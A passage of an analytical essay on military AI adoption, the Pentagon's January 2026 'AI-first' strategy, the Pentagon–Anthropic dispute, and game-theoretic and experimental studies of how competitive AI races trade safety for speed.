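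Horowitz also warned in 2018 that his theory would need adapting to apply to AI, because it explains major military innovations and AI is only a technology that might lead to some. He argued that if armed forces can use much the same AI as shops and banks, it will spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. But the leading militaries will keep their advantage if the most important military uses depend on secret research or very expensive computing.

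Ding and Dafoe dispute the first of these because an army can buy a dynamo without electrifying itself. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as having a technology. The open-weight release of Kimi K3 fits Horowitz's prediction about access, but we can't infer from it whether a weaker army could reorganise itself around the model.

Horowitz's theory suggests that the invented ministry's offices will adopt AI at different speeds. An assistant that drafts letters for logistics officers is cheap and threatens nobody's position. A system that plans a campaign takes over work that senior staff officers regard as their own, and they may resist it however good the model is.

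### The arithmetic of a late start

The model gap and the integration delay add up. If a force's best available model trails the world's best by some months, and the force takes further months to put that model to use, then:

age of the AI in use = model gap + integration delay

Here "age" means how far the AI in use is behind the newest model anywhere. Suppose force A always has access to the newest model, while force B only has access to models four months behind it.

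| | Model gap | Integration delay | Age of the AI in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption: force A | 0 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Slow adoption: force B | 4 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Fast adoption: force A | 0 | 10 days | 10 days |
| Fast adoption: force B | 4 months | 5 days | 4 months and 5 days |

When adoption is slow, B's soldiers use AI that is eight months newer than A's, even though B never has the best model. When adoption is fast, B still adopts models twice as quickly as A, but its soldiers' AI is almost four months behind A's.

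B is ahead only if A's delay is longer than B's by more than the model gap. B's delay can't be less than zero, so B can't get ahead by adopting faster if A's delay is shorter than the gap. This limits the second premise. With a model gap of four to eight months, roughly what the testing institutes have measured, faster adoption can make up for B's worse model only if A takes longer than the gap to put a new model to use.

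The time between updates also matters. If A takes a month to install a new model and updates once a year, its AI is one month old just after an update and 13 months old just before the next, or seven months old on average. If B also takes a month but updates every month, its AI is between five and six months old, so B is ahead on average.

The formula gives every month of progress the same value, which is wrong when the newest model is the first that can do a particular task.

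### Access to a model and changed work

"Integration delay" covers both giving people access to a model, which can take days, and changing how they work so that the model is useful to them, which can take years.

Factories had this problem when they adopted electricity. According to Ding and Dafoe, a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts saved very little energy. The main gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their layout around this. An owner who kept the old shafts and belts would have gained little from buying the newest motor every year.

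Suppose the ministry can give its logistics officers a new model within a month of release. Before the model could order spare parts, the ministry would have to correct its stock records, decide which orders the model may place without a signature and retrain the people who now fill in the forms. That might take 18 months, during which the officers would mostly use the model to write emails. Once the new procedures work, the ministry could switch to the next model in a month and benefit almost at once, because it wouldn't have to repeat all this.

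The case for putting adoption ahead of model quality is therefore strongest when adoption has barely begun, and it weakens as adoption succeeds. If two forces have both reorganised their work and can replace a model within weeks, the one with the better model has the advantage. A new kind of ability could require another slow reorganisation. For example, if the next model can negotiate with suppliers, the ministry will need new rules about who is responsible for the contracts.

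Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is getting from a prototype to "trusted operational use". He said this requires clean data, secure places to run the software, clear authority, human accountability and connections to old systems that weren't designed for it. Most of these have little to do with the quality of the model.

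### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 treats slow adoption as the main problem. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, had also said that the department historically deployed too little AI, as Annett and Giordano reported in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026).

In the strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), Hegseth orders seven "pace-setting projects". Three are for fighting: a competition to find new tactics that use AI, AI agents for managing battles, and better simulations. Two are for intelligence, including one meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The last two are for general work: agents for office tasks, and GenAI.mil, the platform that gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models.

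Each project has a single leader, who must report progress every month and show users a first version within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to name at least three projects that would quickly follow these seven. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, considers this forced copying the most important part. Its paper *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* argues that the department has usually failed at adoption rather than invention, so a few successful pilots would change little.

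Hegseth also told the department's AI office to measure how quickly it deploys AI. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he gave the office 30 days to define these measures for the seven projects. The strategy also calls for measures of use and "mission impact", and future funding is to depend mainly on them. The second premise is about impact, which is much harder to measure than speed or the number of users.

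The most demanding target in the Pentagon's plan is to get the newest models to the department's users within 30 days of public release, which Hegseth makes a "primary procurement criterion". If the Pentagon met this target everywhere and its staff could use each new model well straight away, its integration delay would be about one month, which is less than the measured model gap. A rival with worse models could then no longer get ahead by adopting faster, and having the best model would matter more than it does now.

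Access to AI has already become quick in places. The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, the month before the strategy, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Integrating one of Google's Gemini models reportedly took four days. Stanley's September 2026 figure of up to 2 million weekly users would be about two thirds of all staff.

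Hegseth acknowledges that access to AI does not by itself change how people work. He writes that an "AI-first" force has to redesign its procedures as if today's AI had existed when it first created them, and that adding AI to existing procedures is not enough.

Use of AI in battle is further behind. According to The Cipher Brief, most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. The Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026, the US Army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it is at an early stage. Troops in the field may therefore have no model to use, even when headquarters has the latest one.

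### China's policy of spreading AI

China has made AI adoption a national policy across the whole economy. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which call for AI in science, industry, consumer goods and public services. They aim for adoption of AI agents and "intelligent" devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Success is hard to judge, because a phone with an AI assistant is an intelligent device even if nobody uses the assistant.

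China has some results as well as targets. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about twice as many as six months earlier. Like the GenAI.mil figures, this counts people who have access and use it at least sometimes. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half of the world's total. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. But they show that Chinese factories can install new machinery and reorganise production around it on a very large scale, which is the ability that matters in Ding's theory.

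Ding judged in his 2024 book that the United States was better placed to spread AI. According to Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen's review, he found China behind in software engineering education and in businesses' use of digital technology. That judgement came before DeepSeek's R1 and the AI Plus guidelines, so it may be out of date. But it concerns skills that change slowly, so one policy document would not overturn it.

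The United States ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% for Singapore, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in The Cipher Brief. The country that builds most of the best models is well behind others in using them, which supports Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it. These figures don't prove that wide use brings power. Singapore is not about to overtake the United States, because its economy is far smaller, and Ding's theory is about great powers.

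The best evidence on the Chinese armed forces in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's article comes from a Georgetown University study of 2,857 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned companies and research institutes linked to the military dominate these contracts, but many smaller civilian suppliers also win some. The institute presents this as a system that moves commercial technology into military use on a large scale.

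The contracts show only what the Chinese army bought. A Chinese commander who buys a planning system has to fit it into an existing staff, as an American commander does, and Horowitz's theory gives no reason to think this is easy for an army dominated by old suppliers. The Cipher Brief oversimplifies when it claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow" while the United States first has to pass a bill. American companies had models on classified networks without any such bill.

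If the second premise is right, a ministry that wants to know how dangerous its rival is should pay less attention to model announcements and more to signs of use, such as military exercises, training courses and repeat orders for the same software. These signs are harder to observe than published test scores, which may be why test scores get so much attention.

### Better models can make adoption easier

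A better model may also shorten the integration delay, which the arithmetic so far has treated as independent of the model. It may need less training and fewer corrections, and it may be able to write the software that connects it to old databases. Suppose that, in the slow case, force A's newest model cuts A's delay from 24 months to 12. A's AI is then 12 months old and B's is 16, so A is ahead again, at least until B gets an equally good model four months later and shortens its own delay.

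Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier general-purpose technologies because it could drive its own spread. People had to rearrange factories to use dynamos, but an AI agent can do some of the work of installing itself. If agents can do enough of this work, the fifty years that electricity took to spread are a poor guide to AI, and so is Ding's claim that the number of trained engineers decides the outcome.

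This objection is strongest for technical work and much weaker for decisions about authority. A better model still cannot read a database whose owner refuses to share it. Hegseth evidently expects such refusals, because he requires anyone who denies the AI office's request for data to justify the denial to a senior official within seven days. A model also cannot settle who is to blame when an order goes wrong. A better model therefore probably shortens the delay a good deal in a software office but very little in a chain of command.

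The ministry can find out what is causing its own delay. If officers stopped using the current model because it made too many mistakes, a better one could help straight away, and the minister has a good reason to want it. If they stopped because they weren't allowed to put stock records into it, they wouldn't use a better model either.

### When adoption becomes a race

A ministry that accepts the second premise could conclude that it must adopt faster than its rival, whatever the risks. Hegseth comes close to this when he calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its users intend. The strategy doesn't define the word or compare the two risks to support the claim.

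The strategy also creates incentives to hurry. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by law. The AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI have their funding reviewed. A project leader who delays a tool to investigate a fault will look worse in the monthly figures than one who does not.

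The board can't waive statutes, and Courtney notes that the defence act for 2026 imposes binding requirements while Hegseth demands wartime speed. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which supports the strategy, wants every waiver to come with continuous evaluation and a record that auditors can check. It would also measure how long the department takes to withdraw a faulty update. That would be useful, because the present measures reward people only for installing updates.

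The strategy is about beating China, but its 30-day deadline starts whenever an American company releases a model. The Pentagon would have to meet the deadline even if it had no rival, and it would have to move faster whenever its suppliers did. The department changes its software according to its suppliers' release dates, so it is neither reacting to a rival's announcement nor keeping to its own programme.

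Calculating the effects of delay can lead a ministry to rush if it treats safety tests as wasted time. Cutting the tests of the analysts' tool to one month would save three months. But suppose the shorter tests miss a serious fault that the longer ones would have caught, and the ministry then has to withdraw the tool for a year. If the chance of this is above 25%, shortening the tests loses more time on average than it saves, because a quarter of 12 months is three months. That calculation counts only lost time, and an analyst who trusts a false warning of a missile launch could do far more damage than a year without the tool.

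The ministry could still speed up the parts of adoption that don't affect safety. It could correct its stock records and train the analysts while the tests are running. The analysts could then use the tool properly when it arrives in June, which would probably help the ministry more than getting an untested tool in March that nobody knows how to use.

### Dependence on a supplier

Adoption also makes a buyer more vulnerable to its supplier. The more a ministry changes its work to suit a model, the more it loses if it can no longer use that model. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed that a government can lose access even to a model made by a company in its own country.

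Anthropic was the first AI company to put frontier models on the American government's classified networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Its terms restricted the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. But in the January strategy, Hegseth wrote that the department must use models without company rules that could limit lawful military uses, and he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services.

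Talks broke down when Anthropic refused to lift its two restrictions. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon had never before declared an American company a supply-chain risk. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called this treatment of American laboratories "a strategic gift to Beijing".

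Each side's reason applies well beyond this case. A defence ministry doesn't want a private company to decide in the middle of a crisis which lawful operations its software will support. A company that agrees to any lawful use has to rely on the law to rule out uses it considers dangerous, and the law may not yet cover what its models can do. For a ministry that had built its work around the model, the result would have been the same whichever side refused to give way. The NSA officials who kept using Mythos had evidently found it hard to replace.

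The dispute is consistent with the premise that adoption matters most, since losing Anthropic's models would have done the Pentagon little harm if it had barely used them. But the dispute also shows that user counts or a short integration delay can hide a serious weakness. The Foreign Policy Research Institute makes a similar point about the 30-day target, which only a few companies can help the Pentagon meet.

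Hegseth's strategy offers a partial remedy by requiring systems with separately replaceable parts and published interfaces between them, so that the department can more easily swap one company's model for another's. However, the new model will still behave differently and need its own tests.

The ministry could also keep an open-weight model in reserve. Suppose its home company cut it off and it needed six months to test and install a replacement. Its analysts would have no tool for those six months without a reserve. If a tested open-weight model were already on the ministry's own computers, they would lose about four months of progress but could keep working, because no supplier can withdraw a copy the ministry already has. The ministry would have to pay for the computers and a second set of tests, and its analysts would have to practise with the reserve model occasionally.

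## How knowing a rival's progress can weaken safety: the formal models

The third premise is that reacting to a rival provokes the rival and weakens safety. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with game theory, in which each player chooses its best reply to what the others do. Their models show what the premise depends on, and in several of them, knowing more about a rival makes everyone safer. The models can't show how real people behave, which has to be tested with experiments.

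### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

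The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team equally. The losers' precautions don't affect this chance, because the losers never finish.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. At enmity 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, while at enmity 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

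Enmity therefore measures how bad defeat is compared with disaster. A team can hate losing and still have low enmity if it fears disaster much more. For example, if a team values its own success at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −10, its enmity on the model's scale is 1/11, or about 0.09.

### When both teams know the gap

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like a safety level of 0.6. At that level, the follower can expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lets the leader win, or almost 0.4 if it overtakes by setting its own safety just below 0.4. The follower will overtake, so the leader has to take fewer precautions to stay ahead.

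If the leader lowers its safety to 0.4, the follower can expect 0.2 from letting it win and slightly less than 0.2 from overtaking. It no longer has a reason to overtake. In general, if the leader's safety level is s, the follower prefers to overtake when

s − gap > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > gap / e.

The leader can therefore keep a safety level of at most the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. It won't go lower, because that would only add risk to a race it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit.

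With a gap of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% at enmity 1, 60% at enmity 0.5 and zero at enmity 0.2. It is also zero at this gap for teams that think disaster is ten times worse than defeat, as in the example above. But if the gap between those teams is only 0.05, the chance of disaster is 45%, so close rivals can be dangerous even when both dread a disaster.

The enmity in this formula is the follower's, since the follower decides whether to overtake. To make the race safer, a leader would have to make the follower less afraid of losing, because feeling less hostile itself wouldn't be enough.

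### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. The formulas below are for two teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. Safety levels cannot exceed 1.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose the same safety level, µ/(2e), where e is enmity. At that level, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning just enough to offset the added risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e), so more capable teams take more precautions. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level is the gap between them divided by e.

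Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Risk is lower when µ is 2 because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which is less likely to make up for a difference in capability.

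The modelled race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. "Racing to the Precipice" considered this close to the real situation in 2013, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard it was to build AI. A company that sells frontier models today can test its own, so the last two columns are more relevant to it. In these columns, knowing about a rival sometimes raises the risk and sometimes lowers it. At enmity 0.5 and µ = 1, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. The formulas therefore don't always support the abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know about each other, as the paper later acknowledges.

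Two examples show why, with enmity and µ both set to 1. When the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the winner's safety level is 0.45 if each team knows only its own capability and 0.7 if both know the gap. In a closer race, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.88, knowing the gap lowers the winner's safety level from 0.45 to 0.02, which makes disaster almost certain.

The estimate that the invented ministry should pay up to $53 million to have the rival's model tested was based on the rival's behaviour staying the same. But if the institute publishes results showing that the two sides are level, both laboratories may cut their safety tests. The ministry should subtract the harm from those cuts from the value of testing the rival's model.

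### Promising not to react

In this model, a leader that kept to its own programme would set its safety level at 1 and keep it there whatever the follower does. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that promises to do this, but the outcome follows from their payoffs.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower overtakes with a safety level just under 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, but the leader loses the race. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the same as from winning at a safety level of 0.4. With a gap of 0.1, the leader is better off keeping its promise and losing, since its expected payoff is then 0.45 instead of 0.2. At enmity 1, the leader gets nothing from losing, so it would rather win with very few precautions.

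In each of these examples, the promise makes disaster less likely, but it is in the leader's interest only if defeat is bearable. The promise is also hard to keep, because once the follower has settled just under 0.8, the leader could win with a tiny cut to its own safety, and the follower would then cut again. A law that fixes the length of safety tests would be harder to abandon than a minister's promise.

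This is a problem for the four-premise argument. The fourth premise requires that no decisive advantage is at stake. In that case, losing the race isn't very bad, so enmity is low and the leader can usually keep all its precautions. If a decisive advantage is at stake, enmity is high and close rivals drop almost all their precautions. Reacting to a rival is therefore most dangerous when the fourth premise is false. For reacting to be that dangerous when the premise is true, the teams in this model would have to believe wrongly that the winner will dominate.

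The model also covers only races in which finishing first matters. The invented ministry's analysts would lose very little if the rival's analysts got a similar tool a month earlier, so the model gives the ministry no reason to shorten its four months of tests.

### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. The chance that a state wins is

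P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is what the authors call *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the result is the same as Armstrong and colleagues'.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take more risks when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, but only if decisiveness (m) is high. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, this happens when m is above about 6. Below that, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer. Luck matters more at low decisiveness, so cutting corners doesn't improve a state's chances much, and even close rivals keep most of their precautions. States that discover they are far apart still compete less.

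The paper predicts that decisiveness will rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the range was much narrower and the American government was spending heavily. But the United States had also entered the war, which increased enmity, so it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to decisiveness.

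It is not clear how decisive the AI race is. Frontier models overtake one another every few months, which suggests that a small lead doesn't decide the outcome. A laboratory that expects its next model to speed up its own research would probably disagree, and in the formal models it is the competitors' beliefs that matter.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster too, for example through a dangerous test. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own care does less to protect it. For states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's, their formula gives a safety level 45% lower when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's count, if enmity is 0.9.

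### When a large lead is dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger gap always makes the race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different result by letting states choose when to deploy a risky technology. States that wait can learn how to make it safer, and each knows how capable the other is. If the states are only moderately hostile, or if the follower isn't very capable, the follower deploys the technology while it is still unsafe only if it has caught up with the leader.

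According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper also shows that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A likely reason is that a follower can gamble on a technology that isn't ready, and one that is far behind and greatly fears losing may prefer that to waiting until the technology is safer. In the simpler model, a follower that is far enough behind gains nothing by gambling, because it can't win even if it drops all its precautions.

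If these results hold, the longer lead over China that some American officials want would give American companies more time for safety tests, but it could also make a hostile and capable follower more reckless. Which effect is larger depends on how much the follower fears defeat, which the leader's policies can change.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Knowing what a rival is doing can have a different effect from knowing how capable it is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped developing a dangerous technology. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop permanently. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning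 from what they have built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the extra profit. Each is willing to stop because it knows the other will see this and stop too.

If firms take time to notice that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind and remains exposed to the risk until its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, this can happen if the delay averages more than 15 units of time. The example has a discount rate of 0.1, so a unit could reasonably be a year, which would make the threshold 15 years. Even with the lowest risk of disaster that the example allows, the threshold is about five years. Slow monitoring alone is therefore unlikely to make two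 firms race to disaster if they trust each other to be rational.

Distrust is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. With an average delay of two years in the same example, a firm won't stop if it thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, so both firms race until disaster. Between about 9% and 17%, two rational firms may either stop at once or never stop. Above about 17%, they become less likely to race forever the more they trust each other.

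Very little trust is enough here because disaster would strike after one year on average if the firms kept racing, so stopping together is worth about 8.5 times as much as racing. Firms need more trust when they think the technology is less dangerous. If disaster took 20 months on average, for example, the same formulas imply that a firm would need to see about a 38% chance that its rival is rational.

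Faster monitoring can also make things worse. Suppose a firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational. In the original example, with delays of around three years, the firms can agree to stop at the same time. If the average delay is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. Each firm now loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait for confirmation, neither stops. With delays shorter than seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

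An announcement of test scores shows a firm how capable a rival's model may be, but not whether the rival has paused its next training run or kept its safety tests. If a ministry wants its intelligence to make a race less dangerous, it should look for signs of restraint as well as progress.

### A disaster that hits both sides

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that rivals would keep racing however bad a disaster would be. In this model, two players decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do all human intellectual work. The first to deploy it successfully gains almost everything, and a disaster hurts both players whoever causes it.

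In a simplified example with invented numbers, deploying has a 30% chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 and a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 100. Deploying is therefore worth 70 − 300 = −230 on average. If a player waits and the rival deploys instead, the player faces the same 30% chance of disaster with no chance of the prize, so waiting is worth −300. Deploying is better by 70, and would still be better by 70 if the disaster were worth −10,000.

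Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". It creates what the paper calls a "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region grows as disasters become more harmful, because more deployments have a negative expected value but players still have a reason to go first.

However, this assumes that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Suppose the rival might wait too, in which case both players get zero. With a disaster that means a loss of 1,000, deploying first is better only if the rival is more than 77% likely to deploy. With a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 98%. A worse disaster therefore does discourage a player from deploying first if it isn't sure what the rival will do.

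This may also explain why other models give more hopeful results. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that rivals can cooperate if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of going first. They modelled the choice before a race begins, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a state may pause out of self-interest if losing control of AI would be harmful enough. In some of its cases, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing.

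Tan proposes either making developers liable for disasters or sharing the prize. In the simplified example, if both players received the same share of the prize whoever won it, neither would gain anything by going first. But a minister who is convinced that the rival will deploy and the winner will take everything has a strong reason to race, so it is important to know whether those beliefs are true.

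### What the models leave out

**Repeated play.** In most of these models, players choose their safety levels only once or can't restart after stopping. Real laboratories release AI models every few months and can change their plans each time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change speed whenever they like. If the danger is great enough, firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows the other would respond to a breach. This is harder if firms can hide their internal models, as American companies often do for months, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

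**Safety work that also helps capability.** A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world. Suppose the first 0.3 of safety doesn't slow a team down, because the tests also find faults that would have delayed the product. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can then keep a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0.2, since the follower gains no speed by going below 0.3. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. The ministry's tests may be partly of this kind, since analysts won't use a tool that keeps making mistakes.

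**Many actors.** Armstrong and colleagues allow for more than two teams. With full information, and with enmity and µ both at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 67% for two teams to 83% for five, because the best two are likely to be closer together. But they give every pair of teams the same enmity, and a company's closest competitor may be in its own country. Suppose a domestic competitor is 0.05 behind with enmity of 0.2, and a foreign one is 0.3 behind with enmity of 1. By the same rule, which divides the gap by the enmity, the domestic competitor limits the leader's safety level to 0.25 and the foreign one to 0.3. The leader might blame the foreign competitor for its own weak safety rules, even though the domestic one puts more pressure on it.

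The case where teams know each other's capabilities assumes that their information is accurate. Suppose a follower's exaggerated announcement convinces the leader that the gap is 0.05 when it is really 0.2. With enmity at 0.5, the leader lowers its safety level from 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. The follower also loses, because its expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.05. A follower that cared only about the race would have no reason to exaggerate, but a company may do so to attract customers and investors.

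### Why ignorance is not a remedy

The race is safest when nobody knows any capabilities, but a laboratory or ministry can't create that situation by refusing to read its rivals' test scores. Both sides would have to be ignorant of their own capabilities as well as each other's, and they would have to weigh all the possibilities without assuming the worst.

Accurate information makes the race safer if the leader would otherwise assume the worst. A leader that knows nothing about its rival and assumes the gap between them is zero will take no precautions. If the gap is really 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, knowing the gap would allow the leader a safety level of 0.4.

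The atomic bomb is an example of a race driven by this kind of fear. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing to help build the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear planner, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Better information might therefore not have been enough to stop the project.

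The missile race of the 1950s is another example. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961, the Americans learned that it had four, while they had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race if it had credibly shared its true capabilities. But the Americans built most of their missiles after they learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 by 1965. By the time they learned it, they may have been too committed to the programme to cut it back.

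If the invented ministry has the rival's model tested, it should set its own safety rules before it sees the results, so that a small gap doesn't become a reason to weaken them.

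## What people and AI models do when they fall behind

The formal models assume that each side works out and chooses its best reply. To find out what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people recruited online to play a short AI race in pairs, and reported the results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Despite the paper's title, the players reacted more clearly to a rival who cut corners than to being behind.

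### The rules of the race

Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After each round, each player saw the other's move, earnings, progress and risk.

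The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone furthest at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 units each.

Choosing Unsafe more often raised a player's risk of a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. Under the 60% cap, for example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, so losers kept their earnings from each round however often they had chosen Unsafe.

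The payoff formulas in the paper give these expected earnings, in units, for players who never change their move:

| Player and rival | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Under the 10% cap, Unsafe is the better choice whether the rival chooses Safe or Unsafe. Under the higher caps, a player does best by matching the rival, so answering Unsafe with Unsafe can be sensible and need not come from fear. But under the 90% cap, players who both choose Unsafe can expect about 14p each from the race, when they could have had £1.18 each if both had stayed Safe.

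### What the registered tests found

The researchers registered two main questions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap. They also asked whether people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the higher maximum cut the expected earnings of two players who always choose Unsafe by three quarters. Players' choice of gamble also did not predict their behaviour in the race.

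The researchers added the 10% cap, and recruited players for it, after seeing how the first players behaved. Under that cap, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than under the other two caps. But 69% of the players in this group were South African, compared with 23% under the 60% cap and 43% under the 90% cap. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex, the difference between the caps was no longer significant. People may respond to a large change in risk, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

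### Replying to a rival's Unsafe move

The better-known results come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Fernández Domingos and Han used 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to estimate how the state of the race affected the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe).

The coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round was 0.607. In a level race where the player had just chosen Safe, the rival's Unsafe move therefore multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. If the player had also just chosen Unsafe, the combined coefficients give odds about 2.7 times as high, though the extra increase was only marginally significant.

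People who chose Unsafe in the first round chose it somewhat more often later. Their odds of choosing it were about 1.2 times as high (coefficient 0.217), but this effect too was only marginally significant.

The rival's move has a smaller effect in the model that the researchers had registered for testing risk preferences, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move multiplies the odds by only about 1.3 (p = 0.057, just short of the usual standard for significance). This estimate may be too low, because the researchers matched strangers at random and a pair may have become reckless because its members reacted to each other. The effect has the same direction in both models, but its size is uncertain.

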